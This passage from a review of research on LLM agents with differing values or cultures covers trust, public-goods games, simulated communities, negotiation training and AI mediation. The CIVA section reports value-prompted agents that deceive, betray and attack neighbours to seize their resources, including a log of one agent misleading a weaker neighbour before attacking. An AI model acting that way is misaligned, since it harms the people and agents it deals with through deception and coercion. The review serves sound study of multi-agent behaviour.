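The mixed pairings also seem to have assigned cultures to roles in only one way per dispute, so an advantage for the hospital over its regulator could be mistaken for an advantage of one culture over another. The researchers did check whether the agents followed instructions about emotion, and human readers correctly identified the more reactive DeepSeek agent in 87 per cent of comparisons. For the cultural profiles, they relied on earlier research rather than running their own check. The profiles also apply national scores to individual disputants,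 which is the ecological fallacy again. Comparing the existing agreement scores would be an easy next step and might at least show whether mixed pairs finished further apart.

### Trust between unlike agents

*Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro, 2025) provides the best evidence that a mismatch in values changes how agents regard each other. The researchers first tested how well three models could take on a value. They told each model to attach extreme importance to one of Schwartz's ten values, then gave it the Portrait Values Questionnaire. A model's score was its average rating of items about the assigned value minus its average rating of the other items, so 0 meant the instruction had no effect. Gemini 1.5 Flash, now long outdated, scored highest, with 0.82 in English and 0.70 in Japanese, so the researchers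 used it in the main experiment.

They paired the agents in all 55 possible combinations, 10 with identical values and 45 with different ones. Each pair exchanged ten messages about hobbies or about what to prioritise in a house they would share, and repeated each conversation ten times. The agents then rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for the house conversations.

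| The two agents' values | Trust, in English | Trust, in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4.52 | 4.15 |
| Different, but in the same part of Schwartz's circle | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Neither close nor opposed | 2.90 | 3.62 |
| Opposed | 2.06 | 3.43 |

Every agent ran on the same model, and every value appeared in both identical and opposed pairs, so the mismatch in values probably caused most of this drop. Agents devoted to benevolence, universalism or tradition also tended to get higher trust ratings than those devoted to pleasure or success.

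However, agents can have little trust in each other without being in conflict. These agents did not have to choose a house and lost nothing by disagreeing. Each had a single value in an extreme form, so an agent that cared only about pleasure had little reason to approve of one that cared only about obedience. People weigh several values at once, as Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge, and this gives two negotiators more chances to find something in common.

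Trust fell by about 2.5 points in English and only 0.7 in Japanese. The researchers suggest that the Japanese results reflect a culture that emphasises harmony. The agents also adopted their assigned values less strongly in Japanese, which could explain the smaller drop.

### Different stories in a game about sharing

In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues compared agents that all had the same story to agents that had different stories. The agents, all running on Llama 3.1 70B, played a public goods game. In each round, every player receives tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players, regardless of how much each contributed.

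Suppose four players have 10 tokens each. If all of them contribute everything to a shared pool, it grows from 40 to 60 and each gets 15. If one keeps its tokens while the others contribute, the pool grows from 30 to 45 and each player gets 11.25, so the one who contributed nothing has 21.25. Each player does best by keeping its tokens, but all four are better off if everyone contributes than if nobody does.

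Before the game, the researchers told each agent that its behaviour was influenced by a bedtime story its mother had read to it every night. Eight stories praised cooperation, including a European folktale about pulling up a turnip and an Iroquois legend about a peacemaker. The other four conditions were two nonsense stories, an instruction to maximise the agent's own reward, and no instruction.

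When all four agents had the same cooperative story, they contributed more than groups that shared one of the other prompts, and with the best stories they contributed almost everything. In 400 other games, each agent had a different prompt. The agents told to maximise their own reward earned the most, averaging 90.9 tokens per game, and agents with some of the cooperative stories earned the least. Großmann and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on agents sharing a story.

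The mixed games don't really support that conclusion. Every player gets an equal share of the pool, so whoever contributes least in a round always earns the most in that round. Under these rules, the selfish agents earn more whenever they contribute less than the others, and this would be true even if the other three agents shared a story.

The mixed groups also contained agents with no cooperative story. If the software drew four different prompts at random from the twelve, the chance that all four were cooperative stories is

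(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) = 0.14

So only about 57 of the 400 games would have tested different cooperative stories against one another. The researchers could compare total contributions in those games with those in games where every agent had the same cooperative story. If the totals are about the same, the lack of a shared story did no harm, and the trouble came from adding agents that had no reason to cooperate.

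That result seems more likely, because the turnip and peacemaker stories come from different cultures but recommend the same behaviour. A story's words may even matter more than its plot. In preliminary tests, the vocabulary of the cooperative stories still made agents more cooperative after the researchers removed the plot, though the effect appeared weaker.

### A whole community with one value

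*Human Values Matter*, a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, has the most dramatic results of these experiments. The researchers strengthened or removed each of Schwartz's ten values in agents living in a simulated community called CIVA. Most of the findings concern communities in which every agent had the same value prompt, so they show how a given value affects a community but can't show the effect of differences in values between agents.

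In the main runs, 25 agents running on GPT-4o shared three factories. Each day they observed their surroundings, sent messages, chose where to work and wrote a short memory. They could also give resources to one another, explore, pay to create a new resident, propose a merger of two factories, or attack. Each needed about one unit of resources a day and started with enough for about a week. A factory with capacity *C* and *n* workers produced

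*C* / (1 + e^(−0.3(*n* − 6)))

units, which the workers divided equally. The three capacities added up to 25, and output always stayed below capacity. Twenty-five residents needed about 25 units a day, so the community could never produce enough to keep them all alive indefinitely.

An attack succeeded with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is how many more units the attacker had than its target. An attacker with the same number of units as its target won half the time, and one with two more won 88 per cent of the time. A successful attacker took everything the target had, and the target disappeared from the community. A failed attack had no effect, so attacking always had a positive expected return unless others retaliated later.

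The prompts shifted the targeted values as intended, at least on the questionnaire. On its six-point scale, GPT-4o's score for power rose from 3.2 to 6.0 when the prompt emphasised power. Its score for benevolence was already 5.5 and rose only to 5.9, but removing benevolence lowered it to 1.2. Related values changed less predictably, and by the researchers' own measure, slightly fewer than half of them shifted in the direction Schwartz's theory predicts.

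Communities quickly collapsed when every agent lacked benevolence or security. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low. Removing tradition produced a brief boom, and changing conformity made almost no difference. A community's safety margin, the estimated gap between the population at which it settles and the level below which it tends to die out, was 19.0 residents with no value prompt, 5.4 without benevolence and 21.4 without tradition.

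GPT-5 then read the logs and counted seven kinds of behaviour. Deception and betrayal both correlated strongly with an emphasis on power (0.87 for each). In one log from a community without benevolence, an agent picked out a weaker neighbour and sent it misleading messages before attacking. More surprisingly, an emphasis on tradition was associated with more cooperation, and an emphasis on benevolence with more flattery.

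Zhang and colleagues described behaviour in their prompts as well as naming values, though they stress that they changed only the agents' values and gave no other instructions. Agents without benevolence were told that they were "focusing on your own advantage" and disregarding others' well-being, and agents with power were told that they pursued dominance. It is not very surprising that such agents robbed their neighbours in a world where robbery was profitable and failed attempts lost them nothing.

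### Communities that mix values

CIVA also had mixed communities, in which 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the agents received a value prompt and the rest received none. The researchers tested benevolence, tradition and power, running each setting three times. They measured the average population over a run as a share of the starting population, so a community that began with 15 agents and averaged 9 would score 0.6.

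For benevolence and tradition, survival mostly rose or fell with the share of agents that had the prompt. Communities did better as more agents valued benevolence and worse as more agents lacked it. The number of agents with a harmful value seems to explain this better than the mixture of values does, since a half-and-half community should do worse than one at either extreme if difference itself did the damage. Removing power gave a less regular pattern, with large swings when about 75 per cent of agents had the prompt.

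The researchers also report tipping points, where a few more agents with a value prompt sharply changed the outcome. These tipping points are uncertain because the researchers ran each setting only three times. The study puts the threshold for benevolence at about 25 per cent in one passage and about 50 per cent in another.

Agents without a prompt do not hold an opposing value, and how much they differ from prompted agents depends on the value. Ordinary GPT-4o already scored 5.5 out of 6 for benevolence, so adding agents with a benevolence prompt hardly changed the mix of values. Adding agents without benevolence, which scored 1.2, came much closer to creating an opposition of values. These runs also began with 15 agents instead of 25. If all 15 worked in one merged factory with the full capacity, they would produce about 23 units a day, enough for everyone. Scarcity was therefore less severe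 at the start than in the main runs, and depended more on whether the agents could organise themselves.

Different values may even benefit a community when its task is discussion. Huang, Zhao and colleagues, in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, built communities of various sizes from agents with different Schwartz values, then let them interact freely and write a constitution. More diverse communities had more stable values and wrote more creative principles. The benefits diminished as diversity increased, and extreme diversity made the communities unstable.

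Huang and colleagues vary the range of values within a community, which CIVA mostly holds constant. Their results suggest that more difference does not simply mean more conflict. But agents can produce creative principles without reaching a settlement. A supplier and a buyer, for example, can discuss fairness creatively without agreeing on who pays for a delay. Agreement can also mislead, as in the Peking University debates of Zhang and colleagues, where non-Western agents drifted towards the Western view.

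### Believing that the other side is a threat

Two groups with the same values can also fight over them if each believes that the other threatens its way of life. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025) tested this in a virtual town, where 25 agents, divided into two arbitrary groups, worked, met and talked for three simulated days. Throughout, the software inserted beliefs into the agents' perceptions and memories. Some agents read that the other group threatened their safety and resources (a realistic threat), some that it threatened their values and traditions (a symbolic threat), some both, and some that there was no threat.

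The researchers counted each agent's hostile acts per hour. In their statistical model, the coefficient was 0.33 for realistic threat, 0.16 for symbolic threat and −0.15 for the combination. If the model codes each threat as 0 when absent and 1 when present, these coefficients mean that:

- realistic threat alone multiplied hostile acts by e^0.33, or 1.39;
- symbolic threat alone multiplied them by e^0.16, or 1.17;
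- both together multiplied them by e^(0.33 + 0.16 − 0.15), or 1.40.

A threat to values had almost no additional effect once agents believed that their safety and resources were in danger. Friendly or neutral contact between the groups reduced hostility in the following hour. Nobody had programmed this contact, and it was equally common in all conditions.

Wording may partly explain the difference between the two threats. An agent that strongly feels "physically threatened" has a reason to defend itself, while one that fears for its traditions has no obvious target to attack. The physical threat also combined danger to resources with danger to safety, so the experiment can't separate the effects of greed and fear.

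Abdurahman and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanies hostile replies. When they artificially strengthened it, the model's average hostility rose from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, so the pattern evidently affects behaviour. Statements about threatened values activated the pattern at least as strongly as statements about threatened safety and resources, although realistic threat had the greater effect on what the agents did over three days in the town.

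The experiment suggests that agents in a negotiation may come into conflict because of how their personas describe the other side, separately from whether their values differ. A persona that describes the other side as a danger to the firm's survival might provoke more hostility than one that describes the other side's customs as strange, even if both personas contain the same values. Experimenters should therefore keep any such description identical across mixed-culture and same-culture pairs.

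### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the agents valued, in what they had to compete for and in how much harm they could do.

| Study | Difference between the agents | Scarce resources | Worst thing an agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakamoto and colleagues | One Schwartz value each | No | Give a low rating |
| Großmann and colleagues | Cooperative, selfish, nonsense or no prompt | No, new tokens every round | Contribute nothing |
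| Zhang and colleagues (CIVA, mixed) | Some with a value prompt, some without | Yes | Kill another agent and take its resources |
| Abdurahman and colleagues | Group membership only | Only in the agents' beliefs | Commit hostile acts |

Values about how to treat other people cause most of the harm. An agent that pursues dominance is dangerous to everyone, including others like it. In a bargaining experiment, an honour persona that includes a love of dominance might cause impasses with every partner. If it were paired only with partners from a dignity culture, the impasses would look like a cultural clash. Relationship-first and contract-first agents have a much milder disagreement, and neither aims to harm the other.

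How an agent sees the relationship may also affect which values it acts on. In *CoopValue*, Tang and Yeh (2026) tested 24 models from eight families on 1,778 scenarios, about 40 for each of the 45 possible conflicts between two of Schwartz's ten values. They examined how the models' preferences between values varied with the kind of cooperation, such as returning favours, cooperating with a competitor, or helping without reward. The test measures which of two values a model prefers, so it doesn't show how often agents conflict with each other.

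An agent might put benevolence first when it sees the other firm as a partner and achievement first when it sees the firm as a rival. A questionnaire given before the negotiation would miss this change, so the experimenter would have to measure the agent's priorities separately in a deal-making task and in a dispute.

The effect of a difference in values depends on how scarce resources are. Agents that only discuss hobbies or principles can disagree and carry on, but agents that can't all survive have to compete even if they share every value. Most negotiations fall between these cases, so neither CIVA's collapses nor the benefits Huang and colleagues report are a safe prediction for them.

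The available actions matter just as much. CIVA's agents could gain from killing a neighbour and lost nothing if they failed, so even a small change in how much they cared about others could have large consequences. A negotiating agent can usually only threaten, refuse or leave. An experimenter could test how much the rules contribute by running the same mixed and same-culture pairs with no option to harm the other side, with a harmful option that carries a penalty, and with one that doesn't. If mixed pairs became more hostile only when harm carried no penalty, a company could prevent much of the trouble by limiting what its agent may do, without changing the agent's values.

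## How agents with different values can be helped to agree

An experimenter can make any two agents agree by telling one of them to drop its values. In the late-delivery case, a supplier's agent told to accept whatever the contract says would settle in one round, but it would no longer represent a supplier who puts the relationship first. A higher rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that a method works. It also matters which side moved, how far, and whether each agent still holds its assigned values afterwards.

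### Searching for common ground

Zhang and colleagues at Peking University, who trained agents on survey answers from eight countries, designed a procedure in which two of these agents exchange guidelines instead of arguing. A guideline is a short statement of what a culture considers important on some topic, with a reason and a description. A program scores each one:

*U* = 5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty

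Consistency is the guideline's similarity to the one the agent started with. Acceptance is its average similarity to the other side's guidelines, weighted toward those the other side currently stresses. Novelty is one minus its similarity to the closest guideline the agent has already proposed, which discourages repetition. To measure similarity, the program turns each guideline into a list of numbers and takes the cosine between the lists, much as Hale and colleagues did with negotiators' priorities.

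The search runs as follows:

1. Each agent proposes a few guidelines and gives them equal weight.
2. The program finds equilibrium weights, at which neither side could raise its own score by changing only its own weights.
3. Each agent studies the other's weights, writes several new guidelines and adds the best one if it improves the score.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until neither agent has anything to add.

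The result is two sets of weights rather than one agreed text. In one example, agents for an English-speaking and an African-Islamic culture ended with weights of 0.62 and 0.61 on respect for sovereignty, while human rights and other values remained as secondary concerns. Zhang and colleagues take this idea of consensus, in which each side keeps its core principles and makes concessions on the rest, from John Rawls.

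The formula gives equal weight to consistency and acceptance, but its novelty term makes acceptance count for more. Suppose an agent starts with a single guideline. The program can compare its first new proposal only with that guideline, so novelty is exactly 1 − consistency, and the score becomes 2 + 3 × consistency + 5 × acceptance. When the agent chooses between new proposals, it gains by giving up a point of consistency for anything more than 0.6 of a point of acceptance.

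The equilibrium guarantees only that neither side wants to change its weights alone, although Zhang and colleagues also say that it guarantees fairness in theory. In the lopsided game that Stastny and colleagues used, both players choosing B is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing S. Players with different ideas of fairness disagree about which of the two to choose, and knowing that both are equilibria doesn't settle the disagreement.

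### Why debate gave a false consensus

The researchers tested the search on 457 contentious topics from international surveys, using 7 of the 28 possible pairs of countries. They compared it with two simpler methods, consultancy and debate. In consultancy, each agent answered from its own perspective, then revised its answer once to take account of the other culture without giving up its core position. In debate, the agents exchanged arguments for several rounds and stopped when each endorsed the other's position.

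| Method | Acceptance, all pairs | Acceptance, pairs with the US | Acceptance, other pairs | Values unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured search | 83.9% | 79.7% | 87.0% | 56.4% |
| Consultancy | 38.9% | 24.8% | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| Debate | 41.0% | 28.7% | 50.3% | 50.0% |

After debating, the American and Thai agents both said they agreed, but plotting their final positions showed a drift towards the American side. Both agents came from the same Western-leaning base model, so the American agent's arguments were probably close to what that model would have said anyway, and the Thai agent was easy to persuade. The Thai agent gave in without getting anything in return, which an experimenter who only counted endorsements would have recorded as consensus.

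Consultancy had the opposite problem, as the agents hardly moved. The structured search produced positions roughly halfway between the American and Thai starting points, presumably because the consistency term pulled each agent back towards its starting position in every round. Halfway is a reasonable target if both agents are sincere, but a strategic agent could shift the midpoint by starting from a more extreme position, as o3 did when it sold goods and opened at three times its cost.

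### Would people accept the result?

The acceptance score has little to do with anyone accepting anything. It is based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), perplexity is

exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*)

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *n* = *N*. The researchers measured how well each agent predicted the other's answers, took the gap between the two perplexities, and compared the gap before and after the negotiation.

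A score of 83.9 per cent presumably means that the gap shrank by that much. But the paper's formula divides the final gap by the initial one, which would mean that the search left 83.9 per cent of the gap in place and that both simpler methods did better. The first reading is more likely because the accompanying text says that the search reduced the gap, but the formula should match that reading.

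Even on that reading, the gap can shrink while each agent gets worse at predicting the other's answers. If the two perplexities rise from 12 and 20 to 30 and 31, for example, the gap falls from 8 to 1, or by 87.5 per cent. A real buyer can also find an offer entirely predictable and still refuse it.

Text similarity has a related weakness. "The supplier must pay the penalty" and "The supplier must not pay the penalty" share nearly all their words, so a program may rate them as close even though the difference could decide a dispute. The search also had an advantage over the other methods because it was designed to make the two sides' texts more alike, which probably also raises the acceptance score.

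The figures for unchanged values are no more reassuring. The researchers rated each agent's first and last answers on Schwartz's ten values and counted how many ratings stayed the same. After the structured search, more than four in ten ratings had changed. Consultancy agents kept only 50.0 per cent of theirs although their positions barely moved, and debaters who drifted towards the other side kept the same share. If the measure can't distinguish holding a position from abandoning it, the structured search's six-point lead doesn't show that the search protected the agents' values.

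Speed can also be a misleading measure of agreement. Agents finished in fewer rounds when the researchers gave more weight to consistency and less to acceptance, which the paper describes as more efficient consensus. But if consistency were the only term, the starting guideline would already have the highest possible score, and the search would stop immediately without either side changing its position.

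*A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises the 2025 version of the work and adds large-scale human studies. Such studies are the right kind of evidence, as long as the judges come from the cultures concerned and consider whether they would accept the outcome themselves. The revision also reports that training models on the negotiations cut the "cultural distance" by up to 95.53 per cent. In the 2025 version, similar training moved the paired agents closer together on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and both shifted towards traditional values. A model trained this way might draft compromises well, but it would represent a Thai buyer poorly, because the training removes most of the cultural difference it was supposed to represent.

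### A mediator in the jersey dispute

A mediator can help without changing what either side wants. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, James Hale and Jonathan Gratch had 164 people in the United States play the seller in the KODIS jersey dispute, with GPT-4o always playing the buyer. They assigned the sellers to an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini read each message and rated the need to step in from 1 to 10, and GPT-5 wrote a message whenever the rating was above 7. Human and AI mediators read the same instructions, and both could see how each side had divided its 100 points.

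The dispute ended in impasse 47.3 per cent of the time with the AI mediator, 54.2 per cent with none and 58.0 per cent with a human. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance. With fewer than 60 disputes in each group, the data are compatible with an AI mediator, compared with none, doing anything from cutting the impasse rate by about 25 percentage points to raising it by about 11.

The AI mediator calmed people down. On a scale from 0 to 1, sellers' negative emotion averaged 0.24 just before its messages and 0.18 just after. Negative emotion didn't drop significantly around the human mediators' messages, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in. GPT-4.1 rated the emotions, and its ratings agreed moderately with people's for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for sadness and fear.

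The AI also proposed far more trades than human mediators did, suggesting one after 38 per cent of the disputants' messages, compared with 7 per cent. One human mediator told the two sides that they would both have to make some compromises. The AI was more likely to name a specific package, such as a return for a full refund, with both sides updating their reviews. The agents in Cosentino and colleagues' car sales missed this step.

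Pairs with an AI mediator did better relative to those with a human mediator as the scope for trading increased, though the result for joint gains narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.056). Hale and Gratch left the unmediated disputes out of this comparison, so the AI may have helped or the untrained human mediators may have got in the way. All the participants were living in the United States, and the researchers warn that a model with a Western perspective could make disputes between cultures worse.

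### Mediators with less information

The jersey mediators could see both sides' priorities, which few real mediators could. In the SoCRATES test, Yun and colleagues gave mediators only the background and the conversation. The best of the eight, GPT-5.4 mini, closed 34.4 per cent of the remaining distance to full agreement, and the average was 25.9 per cent. Mediators did best in disputes over transactions, at 41.3 per cent, and worst in disputes inside organisations, at 16.6 per cent. Most studies rely on buyers and sellers, so they probably make AI mediators look better than they are.

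Solar Pro 3 and Qwen3-30B responded fastest when agreement slipped, but they were among the least effective mediators. Messages helped most early on when the disputants were competitive or emotional, and later when the dispute involved three parties or had a long history. *ProMediate* (2026) found a similarly modest benefit from social skill in its hard setting, where a socially informed mediator raised consensus by 10.65 per cent and a generic one by 7.01 per cent.

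The mediators' results fell sharply with competitive disputants, as one would expect, but also with accommodating ones, who put the other side's interests first. The scoring may explain some of the drop with accommodating disputants. It divides the change a mediator makes by the gain that was still possible, so a small loss gives a very low score when the agents were already close to the maximum. If two accommodating agents reach 0.90 out of 1 on their own and 0.85 with a mediator, the score is −0.05/0.10, or minus 50 per cent.

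*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, shows a more serious problem with accommodating agents. Their system, AgentMediation, is based on 330 real civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3 state their positions, a mediator reviews the facts and drafts a solution, and everyone bargains over it for up to five rounds. The researchers ran more than 14,000 mediations, giving either one party or all of them a particular style. A mediation counted as successful only if every party accepted the result.

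| Style | Success, one party has it | Success, all have it | Satisfaction, all have it (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 82% | 54.8 |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% | 61.1 |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% | 58.7 |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% | 53.4 |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% | 44.7 |
| Competing | 29% | 11% | 35.0 |

When all the parties were accommodating, they nearly always agreed but were less satisfied than collaborating parties, who agreed about as often. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus. The evidence is fairly weak, since accommodating parties were only 1.4 points less satisfied than parties with no assigned style, and legal experts judging satisfaction agreed only weakly with the model and with one another. Still, the same problem could plausibly affect cultural simulations. A persona that "values harmony" may accept almost anything, and an experimenter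 who looks only at the agreement rate would conclude that harmony resolves disputes.

Success also depended on the cause of the dispute. It fell to 36 per cent when the researchers had a model rewrite the cases to stress misconduct such as deception, but only to 68 per cent when the rewriting stressed outside events such as natural disasters. Mediators may therefore struggle most when one side feels wronged, which is also when norms about insults and apologies would matter most.

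The 82 per cent success rate doesn't contradict the much lower scores in SoCRATES, because Yun and colleagues kept only disputes that had repeatedly failed without a mediator, while Chen and colleagues used a court database of dispute resolutions. All the main comparisons in AgentMediation also include a mediator, so they show how disputants' styles affect mediation but not how much the mediator contributed.

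### Mediating between cultures

In *CC-Mediation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined why mediators fail when the conflict is cultural. They built 1,661 ten-turn dialogues, each with a culturally grounded conflict, a mediator's message and the turns that followed. They scored the dialogues using the Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity, which describes stages from denying that cultural differences matter to accepting and adapting to them.

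*CC-Mediation* introduces two measures based on this model. The first tracks how long an improvement lasts over the following turns, so a mediator who calms a quarrel for only one message would score poorly. The second, a signed Wasserstein distance, measures how far and in which direction the speakers' stances shifted along the scale. A mediator who makes the speakers more dismissive of each other would get a negative score.

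Current models failed at choosing both when to speak and what to say. They tended to step in at a habitual point in the conversation, whatever the speakers were saying. Their messages were weak because the models seemed to have the relevant cultural knowledge but lose it in the last layers of the network, where the output words are selected. If so, giving a mediator more facts about each culture won't help much, but a better prompt or further training might.

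These measures give higher scores to messages that promote understanding, which may not lead to a settlement. In one dialogue, a French and a Bolivian friend are planning a celebration when they disagree about whether to trust the press. The mediator scored 5 for asking what experiences lay behind their views, and 2 for later suggesting that they return to the celebration. Those scores make sense if the aim is to improve how the friends see each other. But a supplier and a buyer might do better to agree on the delivery date without discussing their views on contracts.

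There is little evidence from people on mediation between cultures. In *Cultural contingencies of mediation*, Salmon, Gelfand and colleagues had Americans and Turks negotiate a community dispute with a computer mediator that proposed solutions, one that used pressure, or none. Pressure worked better for pairs in difficult conditions, such as low trust, than in favourable ones. A company could copy this by letting its mediator push harder when talks go badly, but it would have to check that the mediator doesn't always push the same side.

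### Knowing a norm and acting on it

An agent can learn how the other side expects people to behave, rather than rely on a mediator. *SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this, using 3,060 handwritten scenarios covering 60 countries. In one, a Thai and a Moroccan programmer are planning a project with a Dutch colleague, and the Thai programmer suggests working on 27 April, a national holiday in the Netherlands. One agent is instructed to provoke such conflicts. The agent being tested has a goal, such as setting a schedule, and has to notice the problem without a warning.

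GPT-4o judged each conversation. Its ratings of behaviour ran from 0 to 3:

- 3 if the agent achieved its goal and respected the other person's norms;
- 2 if it respected the norms but gave up its goal;
- 1 if it achieved its goal and ignored the norms;
- 0 if it did neither.

The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 3 in 57.7 per cent of scenarios, 1 in 42.0 per cent and 2 in only 0.3 per cent. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B also almost never gave up their goal for the sake of a norm. When these models failed to satisfy both sides, the other person nearly always lost out. Current models are much more capable and may notice more of the conflicts, but a later test should still report the four scores separately, because an average of 2 could describe an agent that always gives way or one that ignores the other side half the time.

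Knowledge alone didn't produce good behaviour. GPT-4o had slightly more everyday cultural knowledge than GPT-4.1, but spotted the conflict in 45 per cent of scenarios, against GPT-4.1's 69 per cent. Wu and colleagues treat a value as a country's own if more than 80 per cent of its survey respondents agree with it. Up to a fifth of people there may disagree, so an agent could score full marks by respecting a view its partner doesn't hold.

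### Learning from repeated encounters

An agent could avoid that mistake by learning from the partner it is talking to. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) placed a learner with no assigned culture in conversations with a character from China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia. The learner's goal was to get something from the character, who was supposed to grant it only if the learner followed an unstated norm. Afterwards, a judge gave the learner a reputation score of 1 for following the norm, 0 for partly following it or −1 for breaking it.

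In the most successful version, the learner reviewed the whole conversation and its score, then wrote general rules, such as presenting a business card with both hands. Before the next conversation, a program retrieved the rules from the two most similar situations and added them to the prompt, leaving the model itself unchanged. The researchers tried this with six small models and used the larger Gemma 4 31B as both the character and the judge.

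Every model improved. The best, Gemma 4 E4B, went from an average score of 0.13 to 0.34, equivalent to turning about ten violations in every hundred conversations into full compliance. Llama 3.1 8B rose only from −0.13 to −0.03, so it still broke norms slightly more often than it followed them. Scores were generally highest for New Zealand and lowest for China and Japan. A second kind of memory, which the learner updated during the conversation, gave less consistent results and made the Llama models worse, perhaps because a single reply is poor evidence of a rule.

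Much of this improvement came from repeating the same situations. In new situations, the stored rules raised Gemma's score by 0.12 and Qwen3-8B's by 0.06. In a small test of 15 scenarios with invented norms, such as showing respect to children in all situations, memory raised Gemma's score from −0.42 to −0.03. This suggests that the memory does more than remind a model of what it already knows about a country.

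As in SocialCC, an agent could know a norm and still break it. The two Gemma models wrote down rules that were about equally close to the real ones, but with these rules the larger model scored 0.34 and the smaller one 0.16. A judge who knew the norm also told the learners how well they had done, which is help a real negotiator wouldn't get. A supplier who has offended a buyer may notice only that the buyer doesn't order again.

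Only the learner adapts in this study, and it has no values of its own to give up. The problem is harder if both sides learn. Suppose the supplier's agent learns that the buyer likes to get straight to the contract, while the buyer's agent learns that the supplier expects to talk about the relationship first. If both adapt, the supplier opens with the penalty clause and the buyer opens with their ten good years of trade, so they have swapped habits and still don't match. The norm-adaptive agents of Stastny and colleagues faced a similar problem, and a stubborn partner could exploit them.

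Learning a norm may still require an agent to give up less than any other way of reaching agreement, because an agent can follow a norm without sharing the value behind it. The buyer can wait for an apology before mentioning the penalty and then ask for the full 9 per cent. An experimenter would have to score manners and terms separately to find out whether agents manage this. Liu and colleagues deliberately left the learner's goal out of its score, so their results don't show how much of that goal an agent gives up by following a norm.

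### Training a model to settle

*Learning to Negotiate* describes a way to train the model itself to reach agreement. The researchers generated 1,100 dilemmas and had Qwen3-14B negotiate them with a frozen copy of itself for up to seven rounds, giving the two copies opposed personas. GPT-4o mini checked whether they had agreed on a concrete plan and, if so, scored the plan from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A failed negotiation scored 0.

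The model negotiated each dilemma eight times, and training made the messages from the better attempts more likely. The training signal for an attempt with reward *r* is

(*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If seven attempts end in plans worth 4 and one fails and scores 0, the average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.3. Each agreement gets a signal of about +0.4 and the failure gets about −2.6, so the model mainly learns to avoid failure.

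During training, the agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the average negotiation shortened from about 2.3 rounds to 1.9. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's way of resolving the conflict to the original model's in 57 to 63 per cent of the comparisons with a clear winner. A model trained on collective agency without negotiation won only about 40 per cent of its comparisons with the original. Practice at negotiating seems to have helped, although the researchers did not test which part of the training was responsible.

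They acknowledge that faster agreement might mean premature compromise, and one of their examples suggests this. A client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect confidentiality and the other wants to free the innocent person. The trained model's answer is to guide the client towards confessing voluntarily, which satisfies both values only if the client agrees. If the client refuses, the therapist still has to choose between them.

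The reward doesn't measure how much either persona got. Both copies also had instructions to promote collective agency alongside their own objectives, so they shared a goal from the beginning, while two firms in a dispute may not. Because every impasse scores 0, the model never learns to walk away, which was the right choice in a third of Bergemann and colleagues' trades. A better reward would score a deal by each agent's own priorities, and a refusal by the value of that agent's best alternative. A supplier's agent trained this way would have reason to seek a settlement, but also to turn down a bad one.
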